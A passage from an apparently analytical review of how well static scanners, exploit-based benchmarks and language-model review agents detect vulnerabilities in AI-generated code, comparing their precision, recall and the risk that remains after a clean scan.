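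With GPT-3.5 on one of the collections, PromSec improved the security score, but the share of programs that both passed all the functional tests and had no findings fell from 32% to 24%. With GPT-4o there was no significant change. Some techniques also introduced new vulnerabilities. In one task, a model had copied a spreadsheet safely until CodeGuard+ led it to use `os.system` with a `cp` command built from the file names, which allows command injection.

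The results from Dai and colleagues are good evidence that security scores are misleading without functional tests. They are weaker evidence of how secure the code was, because the study still judged security by combining the findings of the three scanners. The models were also small or old by 2026 standards, and a stronger model might repair code that these models deleted. Even GPT-4o passed all the functional tests on only 9% of the tasks in one of the two collections. A language model wrote those tests from reference solutions, so some of them may require details missing from the task description.

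### Testing what a program does

The critics propose running the program and attacking it instead. Peng and colleagues built CWEval to do this, with 119 tasks covering 31 CWEs in Python, C, C++, Go and JavaScript. Each task has a description that doesn't mention security and two sets of tests, one for function and one for security. The security tests are based on outcomes. For a weakness that lets an attacker freeze a program, the test supplies a hostile input and checks whether the program finishes in time. For SQL injection, it checks whether the attack altered the data.

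Peng and colleagues also check their tests. For each task they wrote a secure solution, which must pass every test, and at least one insecure solution, which must pass the functional tests but fail a security test. The insecure solution shows that the tests can detect the weakness, and the secure one shows that a program can do the task without that weakness. CodeSecEval, another benchmark, also gives each task a functional test and a security test.

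BaxBench applies the idea to whole server applications. Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025), in *BaxBench*, combined 28 application descriptions with 14 web frameworks, including Django, to get 392 tasks. Each one goes through the same steps:

1. The model receives a precise description of the requests the server must answer, and writes the application in the given framework.
2. The benchmark starts the application in an isolated container.
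3. Functional tests send it valid and invalid requests and check the replies.
4. Expert-written exploits attack it through the same interface. The benchmark also searches the application's files and database for things like unencrypted passwords.
5. The application counts as correct and secure only if it passes every functional test and no exploit succeeds.

One of the applications is a calculator that receives a sum as text. The shortest solution passes the text to Python's `eval`, which calculates sums correctly but also runs code that a visitor sends. A functional test alone would accept this solution, and an empty function would fail at step 3. Real repairs tended to add code, with secure solutions on average 15% longer than exploitable ones for this task and about 6% longer across the whole benchmark.

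The code details that cause scanner errors don't affect whether an exploit works. An exploit that sends `example.org; cat` followed by the name of a secret file would succeed against all four vulnerable versions of the `ping` function in the earlier table, including those that Bandit or the taint rule missed, and would fail against the three safe versions.

Vero and colleagues call the share of programs that survive their exploits "a sound upper bound for security". If an exploit works, the program is insecure, so further exploits can only lower that share. A scanner's rate can be too high or too low, because misses raise it and false alarms lower it. When they tested 11 models in early 2025, the exploits broke about half of the programs that worked, and the best model wrote correct and secure applications in 35% of cases. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) reports that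 a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, raised this to 60% on the same benchmark, although 81% of its applications worked.

### Exploits leave holes too

The best evidence that this upper bound was far too high comes from the same research group. Von Arx and colleagues had language models write new exploits for the 28 BaxBench applications and ran them on the same generated solutions as the expert-written exploits. The new exploits marked more than twice as many solutions as insecure. If those results are correct, the experts' exploits had missed at least half of the insecure solutions. A manual check of all 71 new exploits found only one that was unsound, so most of the additional detections are probably real vulnerabilities.

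Some gaps in the experts' tests were large. For three applications that handle files, the experts had tested whether an attacker could read files outside the permitted folder, but not whether one could inject a command. The new exploits also had gaps. Among 2,227 working solutions, they missed 164 that the experts' exploits had caught, mostly because they did not check for passwords stored as plain text.

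Some false alarms also remain. Von Arx and colleagues left out attacks that try to exhaust a server's memory or processor, because those exploits often flagged applications over limits that the description had never set. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), which uses the AutoBaxBench benchmark that came out of this work, describes another problem. Each exploit could test for several weaknesses but reported only the first one it found, and different tasks had different criteria for the same weakness. Counts by type would have been too low for some weaknesses, so the study split up the exploits and applied one standard to all tasks.

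Functional tests have similar limits. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), which uses CWEval to track how models have changed over time, calls code that passes these tests "functionally plausible" because a finite set of tests can't show that a program is correct.

Expert review depends on judgment. In the example with the text files, Dai and colleagues counted the original function as insecure because it accepted any folder name. But its caller is supposed to choose the folder, and the function is dangerous only if another part of the program lets a stranger choose it. Experts who make different assumptions about the caller will judge the same code differently. The count of 12 to 19 misses among the 44 programs is therefore also less certain than it looks. von Arx and colleagues found that their reviewers often disagreed about whether an exploit covered a weakness thoroughly enough.

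A more practical objection is the time and money that exploit tests require. Writing the description, tests and exploits for one BaxBench application takes an expert about three hours. The automated method takes around two hours of computing, less than $4 in model fees and 15 minutes of human checking. That is little time and money for a benchmark, which can reuse the exploits on every model because all solutions must answer the same requests. A team reviewing a new pull request would have to create an exploit for that program, and the agents that Pourleyli and colleagues used for such work took hours.

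Vero and colleagues acknowledge that static analysis also has an advantage in principle, because it can reason about every path through a program, while a test covers only the paths it takes. They reply that their exploits target what an attacker could do to the running application, so paths that no request can reach matter less. This is reasonable for a small server with one or two kinds of request, but less convincing for a large application, where a dangerous path may open only after a particular sequence of steps that no tester thought of.

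The existing tests also cover only a small part of what models write. BaxBench tests only web servers, for 13 CWEs, and the 40 applications that von Arx and colleagues added are also web servers. CWEval covers more CWEs, but its tasks are small and self-contained. Neither benchmark includes tasks that call for a Bash script, so neither provides exploits for the commands that agents run most freely.

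## The case for review by language models

Exploits take hours to prepare, and scanning rules miss any flaw that nobody has described in advance. Some companies that develop language models propose that a model should read the code first, work out what the program is supposed to guarantee and look for ways to break those guarantees, with rule-based scanning as a secondary check. They argue first that some flaws can do great damage even though no single line of code looks wrong.

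### A check on the wrong object

This function deletes an invoice on an accounting website built with Django.

```python
@login_required
def delete_invoice(request, account_id, invoice_id):
    account = get_object_or_404(Account, id=account_id,
                                owner=request.user)
    invoice = get_object_or_404(Invoice, id=invoice_id)
    invoice.delete()
    return redirect("invoices", account.id)
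```

The first line admits only logged-in users, and the first lookup checks that the user owns the account. But the second lookup accepts any invoice number, so a user can delete another customer's invoice by submitting that invoice's number with their own account number. Adding `account=account` to the second lookup fixes this.

Security engineers call this flaw an insecure direct object reference, or IDOR. Semgrep (2026) repeatedly found this version in real applications, where the code checked the visitor's access to a parent object and then changed a child object without checking that it belonged to that parent.

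A general taint rule can't distinguish the broken function from the fixed one. In both, a number from the visitor reaches a database query that is safe from SQL injection. A rule that reports this flow would flag almost every page that loads a record by its number. A team could write a rule for its own invoices, but someone would first have to know that invoices belong to accounts. A model can infer that from the names, the database definitions and how other pages do the same job.

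OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026) extends the argument to flows that scanners can trace. Suppose a website lets the visitor supply the address of the next page. It checks that the address starts with a single slash, which should keep the visitor on the same site, then decodes the address and redirects. The text `/%2Fevil.net` passes because its second character is a percent sign. Decoding turns it into `//evil.net`, which browsers treat as a different website. A scanner can trace the address through the check to the redirect, but the danger arises because the site checks the address before decoding it. OpenAI cites a real vulnerability of this kind in Express, a JavaScript web framework, where malformed addresses got past common checks.

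### Why OpenAI starts without a scanner

OpenAI decided not to give its review agent, Codex Security, a scanner's findings to start from. It expects that with those findings, the agent would spend too much effort where the scanner had already looked. The findings also reflect assumptions about which safety checks work, and OpenAI wants the agent to investigate those checks, not just confirm or dismiss a report. It also wants to measure what the agent can find by itself.

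That last reason matters more to OpenAI's developers than to customers. The other two are plausible, but OpenAI gives no comparison of the agent's results on the same projects with and without a scanner's report, which would test them. Neither reason shows that a project can do without a scanner. OpenAI says scanners remain useful for enforcing coding standards and catching simple flows, and that they can be "a strong part of defense-in-depth".

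The more distinctive argument is that a model can test whether a suspected flaw is real. Codex Security can copy a small piece of the program and write a fuzzer, which runs that piece on many unusual inputs. It can also use a solver to check whether any input satisfies a complicated set of conditions. Where possible, it runs an attack in an isolated container. According to OpenAI's documentation, the finding then includes the test results and program output, so a reviewer receives evidence close to the working exploits that critics of scanners ask for.

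Anthropic makes a similar case for Claude Code Security, which it announced in February 2026. It says rule-based tools often miss "flaws in business logic or broken access control". Claude re-examines each of its findings and tries to disprove it before an analyst sees it. Anthropic's guide *Using LLMs to secure source code* recommends starting with a threat model, which describes what attackers might want and how they could get it.

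Anthropic reports that its team used Claude Opus 4.6 to find over 500 vulnerabilities in open-source projects, some of them decades old. This shows that models can find flaws that years of other review missed. But Anthropic gives neither the number of false alarms nor the number of vulnerabilities the model overlooked, so the count is little help in judging code in which the model finds no flaws. OpenAI reports that Codex Security's false positive rate fell by more than 50% during testing. A 50% fall could be from 90% to 45% or from 20% to 10%.

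GitHub, which maintains CodeQL, also supports model-led review. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* describes its open-source auditing agent as "very effective" at finding insecure direct object references (IDORs) and ways around login checks. When *RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) tested the agent, about 60% of its findings were correct, but it found fewer than 8% of the known vulnerabilities. The agent chooses three to five kinds of threat per project and examines only those.

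### Eleven Python applications in 2025

Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) reports one of the first large tests of coding agents on real Python websites. The researchers chose 11 maintained open-source applications with more than 800,000 lines of code in total. They ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4, and Codex with o4-mini, once for each of six kinds of weakness. They checked all 445 findings by hand and tried many of them on the running application.

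| Weakness | Claude Code: real, of those reported | Codex: real, of those reported |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing a login check | 6 of 58 | 5 of 37 |
| IDOR | 13 of 59 | 0 of 5 |
| Reaching files outside the permitted folder | 5 of 36 | 8 of 17 |
| SQL injection | 2 of 38 | 0 of 5 |
| Making the server fetch an attacker's chosen address | 8 of 65 | 8 of 23 |
| Injecting a script into a web page | 12 of 74 | 0 of 28 |
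| All | 46 of 330 (14%) | 21 of 115 (18%) |

Semgrep calls the percentages true positive rates, but they measure precision. It couldn't measure recall because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities these applications contain.

Claude Code's results fit the idea that models are better at finding missing checks than at tracing data. Its precision was 22% on insecure direct object references (IDORs) and 5% on SQL injection. Codex showed the opposite pattern, though it reported very few IDORs. Claude Code's precision on IDORs also varied by application, from 10 correct findings out of 10 in one to none out of 7 in another.

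The prompt probably made the false alarms worse. Whether or not an application had any vulnerabilities of the given type, the agent was told that someone had reported "several" and was asked to find them all. Even so, the runs found 46 real vulnerabilities in popular software. The model fees were $114, or about $2.50 per real vulnerability, but checking the other 284 findings will have cost far more.

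### Newer models raise fewer false alarms but still miss most IDORs

The models of 2026 are much more precise. For Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026), Semgrep tested 17 set-ups on four projects with 275 places that people had labelled by hand, 144 of them real IDORs. These are some of the results:

| Model | Precision | Recall | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
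| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5% | 38.2% | $22.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 83.3% | 29.4% | $2.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.0% | 23.5% | $18.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.0% | 14.3% | $17.61 |
| Claude Mythos, in Anthropic's own security product | 80.0% | 13.9% | Not given |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.9% | 6.7% | $0.17 |

Better models explain only part of the rise from 22%. The applications differ, and the newer prompt explains what IDORs look like, what to skip and how to search. Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026) reports that improving the prompt roughly doubled the recall of the models it tested. Mythos was also at a disadvantage because it ran in a product that looks for many kinds of weakness at once. Semgrep also used a different method to match its findings to the labels.

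Recall is rising too. In Semgrep's July 2026 test, the three GPT-5.6 models found more than twice as many IDORs as GPT-5.5 over ten runs, with somewhat lower precision. But scores from different months are hard to compare. In June, Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) reported an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 39% for the open model GLM 5.2. Semgrep warned at the time that this result came from "one task, one dataset, one run". In August, the same model scored 27% on what Semgrep describes as its standard dataset.

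In the August figures, a finding by Opus 5 is stronger evidence than the lack of one. Overall, 52% of the labelled places are vulnerable, and a place that Opus 5 flagged has about a 76% chance of being vulnerable. Opus 5 found about 55 of the 144 IDORs and missed about 89, so a place it didn't flag still has a 40% to 44% chance, depending on whether the false alarms fell on labelled places. For Mythos, the chance for an unflagged place is about 49%, barely below the starting 52%. That starting figure applies only to this labelled set.

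Pellew and Raza offer the best evidence for relying on models even for ordinary injection flaws. They tested 15 tools on 26 small Python applications containing 676 known vulnerabilities and 120 safe pieces of code that look dangerous. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 50% of the vulnerabilities with 79% precision, while Semgrep's open-source scanner found 17.5% with 20.5% precision. The general-purpose models reached 95% recall for SQL injection and 83% for command injection, compared with 32% and 24% for the rule-based tools.

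Those rates may not hold for ordinary projects, though if they did, rules would add little. The applications are public teaching examples full of deliberate flaws, and the models may have seen the code and its solutions during training. The scanners also ran with default settings. Pellew and Raza sell a competing product that uses language models, but they published their labels and scoring code so that others can check the results.

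### How far a model can check itself

*The state of AI for security*, from Amazon Web Services, describes a test of whether models can tell a real vulnerability from safe code that resembles one. The test has nearly 9,700 scored samples, about half of them safe. In some of the safe samples, a network setting outside the suspicious function protects the code.

When AWS asked only whether the code was vulnerable, the 12 models flagged between 41% and 99% of the safe samples. When AWS then asked them to show how an attacker could exploit the flaw, false alarms fell sharply, but the models now missed between 7% and 44% of the real vulnerabilities. Claude Opus 4.8 went from flagging 96% of the safe samples to 33%, while its misses rose from almost none to 16%. Opus 5 did better with the plain question, flagging 42% of the safe samples and missing 5% of the vulnerabilities. Asking for an exploit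 brought its false alarms down to 25% and its misses up to 17%.

These rates are high partly by design, since AWS discarded samples that the models found easy. The models also had to answer in one step and couldn't run anything, so the test doesn't measure how much Codex Security's container helps. Running a real attack should make a finding more reliable, but it can't reveal flaws in a page the agent never examined.

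### Assumed safeguards and changing results

Scanner makers reply that a model may assume a safeguard exists without checking for it. In Veracode's example, a model reviews a database query and infers that earlier code has made the input safe, although no such code exists. The model then reports nothing, and the reader concludes that it analyzed the code and found no problem.

Veracode supports this with poor evidence. It cites the low rates at which models write code free of script injection (15%) and log injection (12%) as if they measured how well models find those flaws. A model can write a vulnerable page and still recognise the vulnerability when asked to review it. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) supports the underlying worry more directly. It analysed 5,896 false alarms from model-based and traditional tools on C, C++ and Java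 projects, and found that a main cause was losing track of context between functions. Traditional tools had this problem too, so the finding does not justify relying on rules alone.

The other objection is that a model can give different results for the same code. In Semgrep's 2025 test, three identical runs on one application produced 3, 6 and 11 findings. This causes trouble in vulnerability-tracking software, which often marks a finding as fixed when it disappears and opens a new ticket when it returns.

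For *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran five set-ups of newer Claude models five times each on ten small JavaScript applications and compared the findings with those of Snyk Code, their employer's scanner. Findings that Snyk Code also reported were usually repeated, with 134 of 158 appearing in all five runs. Of 161 other findings, 22 appeared in all five runs and 80 appeared only once. Three of the five set-ups produced most of these one-off findings, while Opus 4.6 at medium effort produced none.

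Snyk Code scored 100% because its own findings served as the reference answers, so the score shows only that its results are consistent. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) has a similar problem. It found an agent inferior to Bandit on three Python projects, but it used Bandit's findings as the ground truth.

Repeatable results can also be wrong. In one of Snyk's applications, all 25 model runs reported SQL injection in a function that prints the query but never sends it to a database. In another, all 25 reported a SQL injection that Snyk Code had missed, and Tal and colleagues think the models were probably right. In that second application, Opus 4.6 at high effort came closest to Snyk Code's results, but all five of its runs missed every file operation that Snyk Code flagged as able to reach outside the permitted folder.

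The strongest models have become more consistent without finding many more of the real vulnerabilities. Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026) tested several models five times each on the hardest project in its collection. On a scale where 1 means the same findings every time, Opus 4.8 scored 0.95 and GPT-5.5 scored 1.0, but each found only about 15% of the 27 real insecure direct object references (IDORs) per run. Five models together found 8 of the 27. They caught missing ownership checks in the code for downloading files, a textbook example, but overlooked the same mistake in the code for documents and prompts.

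Variation between runs can be useful when the runs explore different parts of a program. PentesterLab (2026) reports that Aikido ran ten models three times each on 32 recently disclosed vulnerabilities, and that combining the runs improved coverage for most models. This helps a researcher looking for bugs more than a team that needs its security check to give the same result every time it runs on the same change.

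### Using both

Many scanner vendors now recommend using rules to find known patterns and models to find logic flaws. Semgrep's combined product, Multimodal, first uses program analysis to list the places where requests enter an application and the operations they can reach. A model then examines those places one at a time. Semgrep says that models searching alone miss up to 90% of the entry points, though they do well at judging the ones they find.

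In Semgrep's June test, Opus 4.8 found 12.6% of the IDORs with a careful prompt and 43.5% when run inside Multimodal, with similar precision. In August, Multimodal reached 59.9% recall, but more than 40% of its findings were false. By the same estimate as before, 31% to 46% of the labelled places it didn't flag were vulnerable. In the hardest project, it found only two of the 19 IDORs that every model had missed.

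This is good evidence that telling a model where to look helps, although it comes from the company that sells the product. It doesn't show that the guidance has to come from rules. The security firm SRLabs had Claude write a series of narrow review tasks using only a project's list of files. With those tasks, a smaller model, Qwen, found more than either of two larger models did with a single general prompt.

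IDOR tests also can't support the other half of the combined position, that rules should handle known patterns, because no rule for a known pattern would catch IDOR flaws. Supporting it would require running rules alone, a model alone and both together on the same ordinary projects, then counting the confirmed vulnerabilities that only the rules found. Pellew and Raza's results suggest that this count could be small for SQL injection. The file operations that Claude repeatedly missed in Snyk's test suggest that the total would not be zero.

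## How well scan results match independent judgments of security

To measure how well a finding or a clean scan indicates whether code is secure, researchers need an independent way to judge the code's security, but they often do without one. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) lists nine studies of secure code generation from leading software engineering journals and conferences of 2025. Eight of them evaluated code with scanners, and in four of those eight, people also inspected some of the results. However, studies that include human inspection seldom explain how the people's judgments differed from the tools' results.

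### 1,080 programs labelled by hand

Firouzi and Ghafari made that comparison themselves, using programs from an earlier experiment. In *Benchmarking Prompt Engineering Techniques for Secure Code Generation with GPT Models*, Bruni, Gabrielli and colleagues (2025) gave Python tasks to OpenAI's GPT-4o, each of which tends to provoke one particular CWE. GPT-4o wrote a program, reviewed it for security problems and then rewrote it. Firouzi and Ghafari kept the 108 tasks whose CWE is on the CWE Top 25, a list of the most dangerous weakness types, with ten programs for each.

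One reviewer read all 1,080 programs and recorded whether each contained its task's target CWE. A second reviewer independently read one program per task. The two agreed almost completely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.94, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. By these labels, 39% of the programs were vulnerable.

Semgrep had a recall of 54% and a precision of 52%. CodeQL caught less, with a recall of 34%, but 67% of the programs it flagged were vulnerable. The published percentages give roughly these counts:

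| | Semgrep | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable and flagged | 227 | 143 |
| Secure but flagged | 210 | 71 |
| Vulnerable but clean | 194 | 278 |
| Secure and clean | 449 | 588 |

Semgrep passed 60% of the programs as secure, close to the true 61%, but only because its 210 false alarms nearly cancelled out its 194 misses. A study that reported only the pass rate would have made Semgrep look almost perfectly accurate.

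Firouzi and Ghafari also say that 65% of Semgrep's results and 61% of CodeQL's matched the labels. Those rates are inconsistent with their recall and precision figures, which give about 63% for Semgrep and 68% for CodeQL, reversing the order of the two tools. In both sets of figures, neither tool matched the labels much more often than a tool that never reported anything, which would have matched 61% of them.

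### The risk after a clean scan

The chance that a program is insecure after a clean scan depends on the base rate *p*, the recall *r* and the share of all programs that the scanner flags, *q*. Out of *N* programs, *pN* are insecure. The scanner misses a share 1 − *r* of those, which leaves *p*(1 − *r*)*N* insecure programs with no finding. In total, (1 − *q*)*N* programs have no finding. Dividing one by the other gives:

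**chance of being insecure after a clean scan = *p*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *q*)**

For Semgrep, this is 0.39 × 0.46 / 0.60, or about 30%. For CodeQL, it is 0.39 × 0.66 / 0.80, or about 32%. A clean scan by either tool therefore lowers the risk from 39% to just under a third. If a study doesn't give *q*, readers can calculate it by dividing *pr* by the precision.

High recall isn't enough by itself. In the formula, a clean scan lowers the risk only if *r* is larger than *q*, meaning the scanner flags insecure programs more often than programs in general. A scanner that flagged 90% of programs at random would have a recall of about 90%, but a clean scan from it wouldn't change the risk. On Meta's own labels, the detector behind CodeShield had a recall of 79% and flagged about 30% of outputs, so its clean scans cut the estimated risk by more than two thirds. Semgrep's clean scans in this sample cut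 it by less than a quarter.

A finding changes the estimate of whether a program is vulnerable more than a clean scan does, especially when the scanners agree. Of the programs that both tools flagged, 76% were vulnerable. But together the tools caught only 30% of the vulnerable programs.

Semgrep flagged about 270 programs that CodeQL did not, and about 37% of them were vulnerable, slightly less than the 39% among all programs. In this sample, a Semgrep finding that CodeQL didn't confirm was therefore almost no evidence of a vulnerability. Running CodeQL after a clean Semgrep scan also added very little, because about 30% of the programs that passed both scanners were still vulnerable.

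One program that passed both was supposed to redirect visitors only to pages on `example.com`. The code, written by GPT-4o, checked the whole address with a regular expression but never checked the hostname. An address such as `https://example.com@evil.com` may pass this check, although a browser treats the part before the `@` as a user name and goes to `evil.com`. GPT-4o often proposed this code as a secure solution.

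### How far to trust these figures

The scanners may do better on first drafts than they did here. In the programs that Bruni and colleagues collected, both scanners reported the target CWE in 7.4% before GPT-4o reviewed its own code and in only 2.6% afterwards. The review probably removed many of the obvious weaknesses, which scanners are good at catching, and left more of the subtle ones.

CodeQL missed two thirds of the vulnerable programs, even though the choice of tasks should have helped it. Many of the tasks are based on examples in CodeQL's own documentation, either directly or through the scenarios that Pearce and colleagues wrote for Copilot.

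A bigger uncertainty is which findings counted as hits. The reviewers labelled only the target CWE, but Firouzi and Ghafari say that both tools often reported other weaknesses, which nobody checked. Firouzi and Ghafari seem to have counted findings of any type. Their figures imply that both scanners flagged about 166 of the 1,080 programs, whereas Bruni and colleagues found only about 53 programs in their full set of 2,020 where both scanners reported the target CWE. If Firouzi and Ghafari did count findings of any type, the true recall for the target weaknesses is lower than 54% and 34%, because an unrelated finding could make a vulnerable program count as caught. Their precision figures could also be too low, since some of the "false alarms" may be real vulnerabilities of another type.

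Those 53 programs also show that a scanner-based rate can greatly understate the problem. Even if all of them were among the 1,080, a researcher who counted only findings that both scanners confirmed would have reported that about 5% of the programs had their target weakness, while the reviewers found it in 39%.

Bruni and colleagues used their rates to compare prompts and don't claim that the rates are absolute. They cite earlier work in which scanners found considerably fewer vulnerabilities than a manual search but preserved the relative difference between two models. If that relative difference holds, using a scanner to compare prompts is sensible in research, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to run a particular program.

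### A smaller sample with a worse result for CodeQL

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*, labelled 142 Python programs written by models and found 60 of them (42%) insecure. CodeQL flagged 61 programs, of which only 20 (33%) were insecure. Of the 81 programs it did not flag, 40 (49%) were insecure, so the programs that passed the scan were insecure more often than those it flagged.

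A reversal of this size could just about arise by chance in a sample this small, so it doesn't show that CodeQL is worse than random guessing. But on a larger set of 800 programs, half of them safe by design, CodeQL did no better than guessing. A program was insecure 50% of the time whether or not CodeQL flagged it.

Meta's Insecure Code Detector, the rule library behind CodeShield, did better on the 142 programs. Its recall was 68%, and a clean scan lowered the risk that a program was insecure from 42% to 30%, a reduction similar to Semgrep's in the larger sample. But its precision was only 53%, far below the 96% that Meta measured on its own benchmark. The gap suggests that the 96% depended heavily on the test, but it doesn't show that Meta's figure was wrong, because the programs and labels both differed.

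Xu and colleagues wanted to show that scanners are unsuitable for scoring their benchmark and that a small language model they had trained to recognise insecure code should do it instead. On the 142 programs, this judge's clean verdicts were wrong 15% of the time, much less often than either scanner's. However, they used the same judge to score their own method, and they checked their labels against the verdicts of other language models. General-purpose models did poorly as judges on the set of 800. GPT-5.5 called 670 of the programs insecure, which gave it a recall of 91% but an accuracy of only 58%.

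CodeQL's flag rate varies widely between these studies. It flagged 43% of the programs here, 20% of those that Firouzi and Ghafari labelled, and about 1% of the SafeCoder programs that Dai and colleagues scanned. *PurpCode* (2025) reports rates between 0.7% and 6.1% on outputs from several models for one of Meta's benchmarks. A manual check in that paper found false positives among the weaknesses that CodeQL reported most often. Readers therefore can't apply one study's recall or precision figure for CodeQL to another setting without knowing the tasks and the query set.

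### Comparing flags with exploits, tests and a judge

Lunghi and colleagues compared scanner flags with each benchmark's security check. BaxBench uses exploits, SecEvalPlus (140 tasks from CodeSecEval) uses security tests, and RiskyPy (73 newer tasks) uses a language model to judge whether a program contains a vulnerability exploitable in the context of the task.

They ran Semgrep and Bandit on every program and counted a program as flagged if either tool reported anything above a set severity. They compared only working programs, so an empty function couldn't count as secure. The last column of this table comes from applying the formula to their published figures.

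| Benchmark | Model | Working programs | Insecure before the scan | Insecure after a finding | Insecure after a clean scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 166 | 41.0% | 38.6% | 42% |
| BaxBench | Qwen2.5-72B | 67 | 61.2% | 68.0% | 57% |
| SecEvalPlus | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 347 | 62.0% | 75.0% | 62% |
| SecEvalPlus | Qwen2.5-72B | 280 | 81.1% | 80.0% | 81% |
| SecEvalPlus | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 102 | 87.3% | 83.3% | 88% |
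| RiskyPy | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 211 | 45.5% | 47.6% | 27% |
| RiskyPy | Qwen2.5-72B | 181 | 58.0% | 61.2% | 48% |
| RiskyPy | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 53 | 56.6% | 60.0% | 46% |

The table leaves out Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on BaxBench, where only 12 of its applications worked.

DeepSeek-V4.1-flash is the most capable of the three models and the only recent one. The scanners flagged 32% of its exploitable BaxBench applications and 36% of the others, so neither a finding nor a clean scan was much evidence of whether an application was exploitable. On SecEvalPlus, they flagged only 12 of its 347 programs. Nine of those 12 were insecure, as were about 206 of the 335 programs with no findings. By the formula, the risk that a program was insecure after a clean scan was 0.620 × 0.958 / 0.965, which is still 62%.

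Clean scans were informative only on RiskyPy, where 45.5% of DeepSeek's programs were insecure overall, compared with about 27% of those with clean scans. That is a larger relative drop than Semgrep's on the GPT-4o programs, but it is based on only about 22 programs, about 6 of them insecure, so a couple of different verdicts would change the 27% noticeably. DeepSeek also did every task three times, so the 22 programs could come from as few as eight tasks.

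Lunghi and colleagues conclude that flags are "barely more likely than chance to mark insecure code". Their data support this for the two scanners, the settings and the benchmarks they used. Whether the conclusion holds elsewhere depends on what caused these results.

### Tasks that attract findings

RiskyPy's tasks come from an automated process described by Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *RiskyPy*. They listed 12 kinds of programming in which weaknesses are common, such as running shell commands, reading files and parsing XML. A language model wrote a task for every combination of up to three of these, without mentioning security. Each task then had to pass several checks:

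1. A language model judged whether the task was realistic and left the programmer free to choose a method.
2. A small model, Ministral 3B, had to produce working code for it. If it failed, the process simplified the task and tried again.
3. GPT-4o-mini also wrote a solution, and Bandit or Semgrep had to report at least one finding on it. If neither did, a model reworded the task to encourage riskier choices.

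This process kept 101 of 298 tasks (Lunghi and colleagues used a version with 73). The third check makes high recall almost inevitable, since a task stays in the set only if a scanner can find something in a typical solution. Pattern rules can't detect missing authorization checks, so these never appear among the findings on those solutions.

Still, the scanner check removed only 12 tasks. The tasks' subject matter alone seems to produce most of the findings. When Chenail-Larcher and colleagues tried two small models on tasks that had failed the second check, Bandit still flagged about 70% of the programs. Scanners report many findings in code that starts processes and parses XML, whether or not an attacker could exploit them. In the version that Lunghi and colleagues used, the scanners flagged almost 90% of DeepSeek's working programs, so their findings could hardly separate secure programs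 from insecure ones.

SecEvalPlus has the opposite bias. Lunghi and colleagues chose it partly because many of its weaknesses have no code pattern that a rule could match. The scanners' recall of about 5% on it is therefore a fair measure of how well they detect such weaknesses, but it is too low to use as an estimate for weaknesses in general.

Bruni and colleagues also scanned GPT-4o-mini's solutions to HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming exercises, and neither Semgrep nor CodeQL reported any vulnerabilities. Most of these exercises probably leave little room for vulnerabilities, so a clean scan is likely to be right but adds almost no information.

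### One rule behind most of the BaxBench flags

The BaxBench result depends heavily on a single Semgrep rule, `avoid_app_run_with_bad_host`. It fires when a web server listens on the address `0.0.0.0` and so accepts connections from any network the machine is on. The warning is reasonable for a programmer testing an unfinished website on a laptop, but BaxBench runs each application in a container and requires it to listen on that address so that the tests and exploits can reach it.

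The rule therefore flags applications for following their instructions. Counting applications that didn't work, Semgrep flagged about 86 of the 252 that DeepSeek wrote, while Bandit flagged only about two. When the same model repeated the tasks with Semgrep interrupting it, the address rule alone flagged 78 programs, presumably almost all of them BaxBench servers. Most of the flags in the BaxBench rows of the table are probably about the address.

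A team with a similar set-up would quickly switch this rule off, so the low precision on BaxBench partly results from using an untuned rule set. Switching it off would not improve recall, however. If most flags concern the address, most of the exploitable applications that count as caught were caught by accident. Without the rule, the scanners would flag very few applications, and a clean scan would still leave the risk at about 41%.

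The results also depend on the rest of the rule set. Lunghi and colleagues used 225 Semgrep rules as published, and only 11 of them interrupted a model in their guidance experiments. One of those 11 flags any request to a web address that the program computes while running, which many RiskyPy tasks require. A security engineer could remove rules like this and add others for the web frameworks that a project uses. Lunghi and colleagues also needed tools fast enough to run after every line, which ruled out CodeQL, and they acknowledge that more precise tracking of data could change their results. This evidence against scanners is strongest for the default settings, which many people use when they first run a scanner.

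### Experts who disagree about the same code

To check the RiskyPy judge, Lunghi and colleagues asked two software engineers, with seven and eight years of experience, to label the same 50 programs as secure or insecure. The engineers agreed on only 33 programs. One labeled 20 programs insecure and the other labeled 33 insecure, so the estimated share of insecure programs was 40% or 66%, depending on the engineer.

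The two engineers agreed on 66% of the programs. They would have agreed on 47% if they had assigned labels at random at the same rates, which gives a kappa of 0.36. The judge agreed with each engineer slightly more often than the engineers agreed with each other. On the 33 programs where both engineers gave the same label, the judge gave it too in 28 cases. The judge seems about as good as a typical expert, but the experts don't apply the same standard.

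When a scanner flags nearly every program, its precision depends largely on how strict the reviewer is. Suppose a scanner flags 90% of programs. If a reviewer judges 40% of all the programs insecure, the scanner's precision must lie between 33% and 44%. If a stricter reviewer judges 66% of them insecure, the precision of the same findings must lie between 62% and 73%.

Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers agreed far more because they had a narrower question. It is easier to decide whether a program contains SQL injection than whether it contains any weakness that someone could exploit in context. The narrow question gives more reliable labels but doesn't cover a program's other weaknesses. A team that wants to know whether code is safe to run needs an answer to the broad question, on which competent people disagree roughly a third of the time.

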